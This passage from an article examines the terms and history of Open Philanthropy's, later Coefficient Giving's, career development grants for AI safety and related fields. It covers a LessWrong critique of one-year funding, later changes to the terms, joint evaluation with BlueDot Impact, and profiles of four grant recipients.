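The policy stops Open Philanthropy from paying for time somebody else is already paying for. It also means recipients who find work quickly can't keep the rest of the grant as savings, which they might need if the new job doesn't last.

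### Whether to quit a job for a grant

Another LessWrong user replied to Putz's description of the program that people should mostly avoid making large career changes based on Open Philanthropy funding, and should not quit a job for a promise of one year's funding. The user argued that career changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on fitting in with the funders' politics or with Open Philanthropy's concern for its reputation.

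The critic also advised people to give little weight to promises of later grants, even from well-meaning staff. It would be safer, the critic said, to negotiate two or three years of funding at the start, or to find another funder for the following year or two. Even so, the critic thought it often made sense to accept money from almost anyone.

The critic was almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. The critic quotes their own earlier comment about right-of-centre policy work, and users in the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* attribute the claim in it to Habryka. According to the same thread, Habryka had said that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures no longer funded Lightcone, so he had a stake in the matter. The exchange with Putz probably took place in the winter of 2024–25, because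 the critic mentions a recent comment from a discussion soon after the November 2024 US election.

Habryka made a fuller case in a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He argued that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said projects had to be obviously low-risk because staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts, who had invited Open Philanthropy to respond, called the episode "pretty one sided".

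In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and would not expand into new causes by default. It stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and it didn't plan to fund research on whether AI systems could matter morally. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz apparently accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, though he said he hadn't intended one.

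Luke Muehlhauser, the investigator for the 2020 AI policy scholarships, responded to the criticism in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He wrote that Good Ventures did think it was the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that the limits were much narrower than critics claimed. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors and had more trouble finding good projects than finding money for them.

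By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding research on the moral status of AI and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. The critic is right that a funder's priorities can change faster than a career. A student who started a four-year doctorate on AI moral status in 2023 would have seen the largest funder in the field rule out the subject and then reconsider before the student graduated.

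None of these examples involves a career development grant, however. Putz's point that the grants are one-off also answers part of the objection, since threatening not to renew a grant puts little pressure on someone who never expected a renewal. The advice to have savings or another plan before leaving a job still holds and, if anything, applies more strongly to a grant that normally ends within a year. The worry about renewal would still apply to doctoral students if the program funded only the first part of their studies.

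The critic agreed that PhDs were a common kind of longer grant and that much of the other funding could reasonably be shorter. The critic and Putz still disagreed about what happens when the money runs out. Putz expected most people to have found a job by then. The critic thought that very few organisations could fund good safety work, and that people under financial pressure tended to end up at the big companies building more capable AI. Longer grants, in the critic's view, would give them time to choose. The critic acknowledged a decent chance that the funding situation would change within a year or two.

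By rough estimates, Open Philanthropy gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder gave about $60 million. Coefficient Giving was expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, and the other main funders nearly $800 million combined. More money should mean more jobs and less dependence on one funder's opinions, though Putz was only guessing about how quickly recipients find work.

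### The terms under Coefficient Giving

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the program kept its name, stated aim and rolling applications. But by July 2026, Coefficient Giving had changed several details of the terms Open Philanthropy published in 2025.

The most noticeable change for applicants is that the word limits for the proposal and the personal statement fell from 500 to 250 each. Applicants still have to show that they have thought "in a critical and reasonably detailed manner" about the career the activity could lead to and how that career could reduce catastrophic risk. Career changers whose route needs explaining have less room to do so, although staff can still ask for more information or hold a short interview.

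Coefficient Giving also added a requirement that recipients report any other income or funding they receive during the grant, including paid work, and that degree students report changes in their enrolment. Most of this was already in the July 2025 policy, which covered jobs, other grants and enrolment. But the new wording for degree students is broader. The earlier wording referred to awards for tuition and living expenses, so an ordinary summer job might not have counted.

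Coefficient Giving cut one of its ten examples of possible applicants, a person who wants to attend journalism school. It also replaced "journalism schools" with "policy schools" in its advice on when to submit separate applications. The two matching edits look deliberate, but they don't amount to a ban on journalism, since Coefficient Giving still considers a wide range of careers.

The July 2026 version is missing both footnotes. One defined improving the long-term future, and the other was a warning that Open Philanthropy might not make an award if it couldn't comply with local laws. Coefficient Giving probably still considers local laws when making awards, so the footnotes may have disappeared for technical reasons. The program's statement of purpose still includes the words "improve the long-term future", and there is no good evidence that Coefficient Giving meant to change what they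 cover.

### Joint evaluation with BlueDot Impact

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for "the next several weeks" but would still make the final decisions itself. BlueDot, founded in 2022, runs courses on AI safety and started making grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving is one of BlueDot's funders. The program's terms already allowed staff to share applications with outside advisors.

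In April 2026, BlueDot had a similar program that was open to fewer people. Its *Career Transition Grants* funded only full-time work on AI safety and were meant for people who had taken or taught BlueDot's courses or were active in its community. Applicants sent a proposal of one or two pages. Recipients wrote weekly updates, had a longer conversation with BlueDot every three months and submitted a short report at the end. This is much closer supervision than Coefficient Giving's published terms describe.

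By November, BlueDot's Career Transition Grants also covered biosecurity and no longer required any connection to BlueDot. The grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot had awarded 84 of them, totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. In less than a year, it had given out about 70 percent as much as the published total for Open Philanthropy's renamed program from 2022 to mid-2025.

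An engineer who wants to spend six months moving into AI safety could plausibly apply to either BlueDot's program or Coefficient Giving's. BlueDot takes about two weeks to decide, while Coefficient Giving aims for six weeks. BlueDot may also suit people who could manage without a grant, because it asks what the money would improve, such as how soon they could start or how ambitious their plan could be. Coefficient Giving generally looks for applicants who can't find enough funding elsewhere.

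Other applicants have less choice. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it doesn't consider the most direct route for most people. It also won't fund anyone who wants to keep a part-time job, and it can't send money to some countries, including India and China. Coefficient Giving funds degrees, has rules for combining a grant with part-time work, and accepts applicants from any country.

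It is unclear whether the joint evaluation has ended. Coefficient Giving still displayed the notice in July 2026, about two months after adding it, and doesn't appear to have announced an end date. BlueDot's terms in November don't mention the arrangement.

### Four recipients

Coefficient Giving has published profiles of four of the program's grant recipients, all of whom went on to work or study in relevant fields. Because it chose whom to profile, these cases illustrate the outcomes it hopes for but can't show how often they happen.

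Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to move into AI safety after taking a BlueDot course. The grant allowed her to quit her job, spend a summer preparing and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. This was the kind of risk the LessWrong critic warned about, but it worked out well for her. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she co-wrote a widely used test for "jailbreaks", attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards. She now looks for signs of misalignment in advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute.

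Robi Rahman moved from chemical engineering into AI safety after three years of "earning to give", or working to donate much of one's income. While completing a master's in data science at Harvard, he received a grant for four months of part-time self-study and internships. He built an algorithm to identify endangered wildlife and helped with research and writing for Stanford's 2023 AI Index Report. He later tracked AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

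Bryce Cai had co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use. His grant covered three to six months of living expenses, and he planned to spend the time on introductory AI safety projects. He changed the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. He spent it developing a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and SecureBio then hired him full-time. A program that held recipients strictly to their proposals might have prevented him from changing his plan.

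The fourth is Cecil Abungu, the legal researcher who received one grant to move into AI governance and another for a doctorate at Cambridge. While doing the doctorate, Abungu also works at the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

Most of these grants seem to predate the renaming. Abungu's two grants came in 2021 or earlier. Rahman's probably dates from 2022 or early 2023, given the work on the AI Index. Souly had spent two years at the institute by 2026, after a master's and an internship, so her grant probably dates from about the same time as Rahman's. Only Cai, who reconsidered his career after health problems in 2023, is likely to have applied under the new name.

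The profiles therefore provide little evidence about the wider eligibility of 2023, but they support Stern's statement that the program was already paying for more than degrees. Neither Rahman's grant nor Abungu's first grant was for a degree.

Two of the four also said what they would have done without the money, the question behind Zabel's main doubt about scholarships in 2018. Cai estimated his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer. Abungu would probably have had to do other work to pay for the doctorate. Neither said the career change would not have happened.
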